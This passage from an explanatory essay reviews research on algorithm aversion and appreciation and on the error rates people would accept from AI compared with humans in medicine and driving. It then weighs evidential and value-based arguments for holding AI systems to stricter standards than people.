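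In two later studies, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and the model beat them by a much wider margin. It was off by about four places, and people were off by about eight. In the larger study, people who had seen neither perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.36 among those who had seen both. The two groups were almost equally confident in their own estimates, at 2.92 and 2.90.

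Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. They then calculated

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When participants thought advice came from an algorithm, they moved their estimates 45% of the way toward it on average, so someone who guessed 143 pounds and was told 163 would settle on 152. When they thought the same number came from other people, they moved 30% of the way. The gaps were similar when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would be attracted to another. In another experiment, 88% chose to be paid according to an algorithm's estimate instead of another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. A group of 119 academics who tried to predict the attraction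 result expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make an error. Dietvorst's participants also tended to prefer the model or be indifferent before they saw it perform. People seem to expect a lot from algorithms and quickly think less of them after seeing errors. Anyone who uses a chatbot regularly has seen its errors, so Dietvorst's result is probably the better guide to how people treat familiar AI systems, though his model was far simpler than a chatbot.

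Recent reviews find that the preference depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). With an aversion of that size, a person judging an AI system would give a better rating than a person judging a human alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another review, of more than 160 studies, which concluded that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives sales forecasts as an example of a task where people tend to prefer AI.

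In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and participants from the West Point military academy rejected correct advice from a decision aid about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study calls this algorithm aversion. But people also discount good advice from other people, as Logg's participants did, so some of these rejections may not be due to the advice coming from an algorithm.

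### What error rate would people accept?

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI system to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the system misclassified the first patient. The team noticed how sceptical this made them and asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept on this task from people, and then from AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average answers from 44 staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

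The survey was small and informal, and the respondents included secretaries. The researchers also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer would have changed the average acceptable rates to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. Still, the system's error rate in an earlier test was 13%, which was similar to people's 10% to 14% but nearly twice what the staff would accept from it.

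Other medical studies mostly point the same way. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, which also covered dermatology and radiology, 64.1% said that AI for disease screening should be better than the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that advises a specialist. The higher figure is odd, since the specialist could catch some of the AI's errors.

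In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women said they would accept a missed cancer more readily from a radiologist than from an AI system, because people make mistakes but technology ought to work. Malik cites research on this expectation, which psychologists call the "perfection scheme". Two of the women gave a different reason, that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day but an AI system's errors would be systematic.

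Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, were less concerned about whether a person or an AI system made the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, they ranked combinations of features, and who made the decision mattered little next to features such as the error rate and whether somebody checked the result. Lenskjold's staff answered two nearly identical questions in a row, one about people and one about AI, which may have encouraged them to give different answers.

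Drivers also say they want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu reported that 499 people they surveyed wanted the cars to be four to five times as safe. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found in three studies with 4,566 people that participants demanded an extremely high level of safety, partly because most drivers think they are better than average. Waymo's injury crash rate on city streets is already between a fifth and a sixth of its human benchmark, so it would meet the standard in the 2019 survey. People may be less demanding as customers than as survey respondents. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers choosing between human and algorithmic decision makers responded more to costs and benefits than to accuracy.

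### Arguments that more evidence would settle

A stricter standard for AI isn't justified just because people want one. Under parity, an AI system may take over a job once its error rate matches the human baseline, whereas a stricter standard requires fewer errors, for example half as many.

The short track record of AI systems is a good reason to require, at first, that they be more accurate than people. If people get 2% of cases wrong and a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an AI system does better, the system's error rate in testing has to be below 2% by a margin that depends on the size of the test.

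| Cases in the test | Most errors the AI system can make | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 176 | 1.76% |
| 100,000 | about 1,926 | 1.93% |

The regulator requires proof that the system's true error rate is below 2%, but not by any particular amount. With 1,000 cases, that proof takes an observed error rate of 1.2%, which is 40% lower. This margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the argument supports a temporary standard. The argument applies again, to some extent, after each big change to the software.

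Errors that every copy of a system repeats can cause many failures on the same day. A lower average error rate does little to prevent this, because a system with half the human error rate could still make all its errors at once. Gradual releases and independent backups address the problem more directly, and developers can find out how much of either a system needs by measuring how closely its copies' errors are correlated.

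Failures that are hard to explain are also hard to predict, which is a good reason to trust an AI system less than an equally accurate person wherever a hospital or company can't say which cases the system gets wrong. People's explanations of their own errors are often unreliable too, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed, but their colleagues know roughly when to expect errors. Enough testing could show when to expect an AI system's errors, even if nobody could explain an individual failure.

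A stricter standard for AI, however, keeps people doing work that an AI system would do with fewer errors. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious errors a year in some job and an AI system would make 900, falling by 80 a year as developers improve it. A regulator who requires the system to make half as many errors as people will wait five years. In that time, people will make 1,300 more serious errors than the AI system would have. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND research organisation made a similar comparison for driverless cars in 2017. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer.

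The argument for early use fails if the system would really make 1,100 errors a year, and a short trial can't easily distinguish 1,100 from 900. It also depends on the AI system replacing average workers and on no early disaster turning the public against it. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system with a long record.

Software is easy to correct, so a system that starts out as accurate as a person may soon be more accurate, which is another argument for using it early. But someone has to find and repair its errors. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that AI medical devices approved in the United States are usually "locked", so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. Regulators can judge whether a developer corrects errors quickly by looking at how long its past repairs took and how often the same fault came back, as it did with Waymo's cars in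 closed freeway lanes.

### Arguments that rest on values

Some people want a stricter standard for AI because they think no person can answer for its errors. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine closely enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan replies that companies are responsible for their products even when the products behave unexpectedly, and that it is good if this makes companies more cautious. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already answer for errors made with machines they don't fully understand.

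The law doesn't always assign responsibility for an error to someone who could have prevented it. Williams describes a New York court policy, in force since June 2026, that offers judges a model rule on AI-assisted filings. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have checked it. They can find an invented case by searching for it, but they would have to redo the research to find an important case that the AI system left out. New York's official guidance also tells legal aid programmes to track their own AI error rates. By contrast, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes the company behind a self-driving car responsible for how the car drives, and largely protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution.

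Rules like Britain's address worries about uncompensated victims or careless developers better than a lower error rate would. Some people would still object that a company's payment is no substitute for a person who feels guilt and can ask for forgiveness. More data can't settle that objection, which may matter a great deal for a judge's sentence but hardly at all for a misread postcode.

People also disagree about whether AI should have to explain its decisions better than humans do. Someone refused a loan or parole may think they are owed the real reason, even if giving it wouldn't make later decisions more accurate. Durán and Jongsma cite work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI shouldn't be held to a higher standard of transparency than people, because human decisions are also hard to inspect. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human decision makers normally give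 their real reasons, but it would equally support demanding better explanations from both people and AI.

People also disagree about whether 100 deaths in one day are worse than 100 deaths spread over a year. Someone who thinks the single disaster is worse, perhaps because it can destroy a whole community, could reasonably demand a lower average error rate from an AI system whose copies fail together than from people. Someone who thinks they are equally bad would need another reason to demand it.

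Finally, an AI system that causes fewer deaths may kill different people. If driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 50, and the new crashes are unrelated to the old ones, nearly all of the 50 people killed would have survived if humans had kept driving. Their families might reject the lower total as a justification. But if the city keeps its human drivers, nearly all of the 100 people killed would have survived with driverless cars. Their families would have the same complaint, although nobody could tell them that driverless cars would have saved their relatives.
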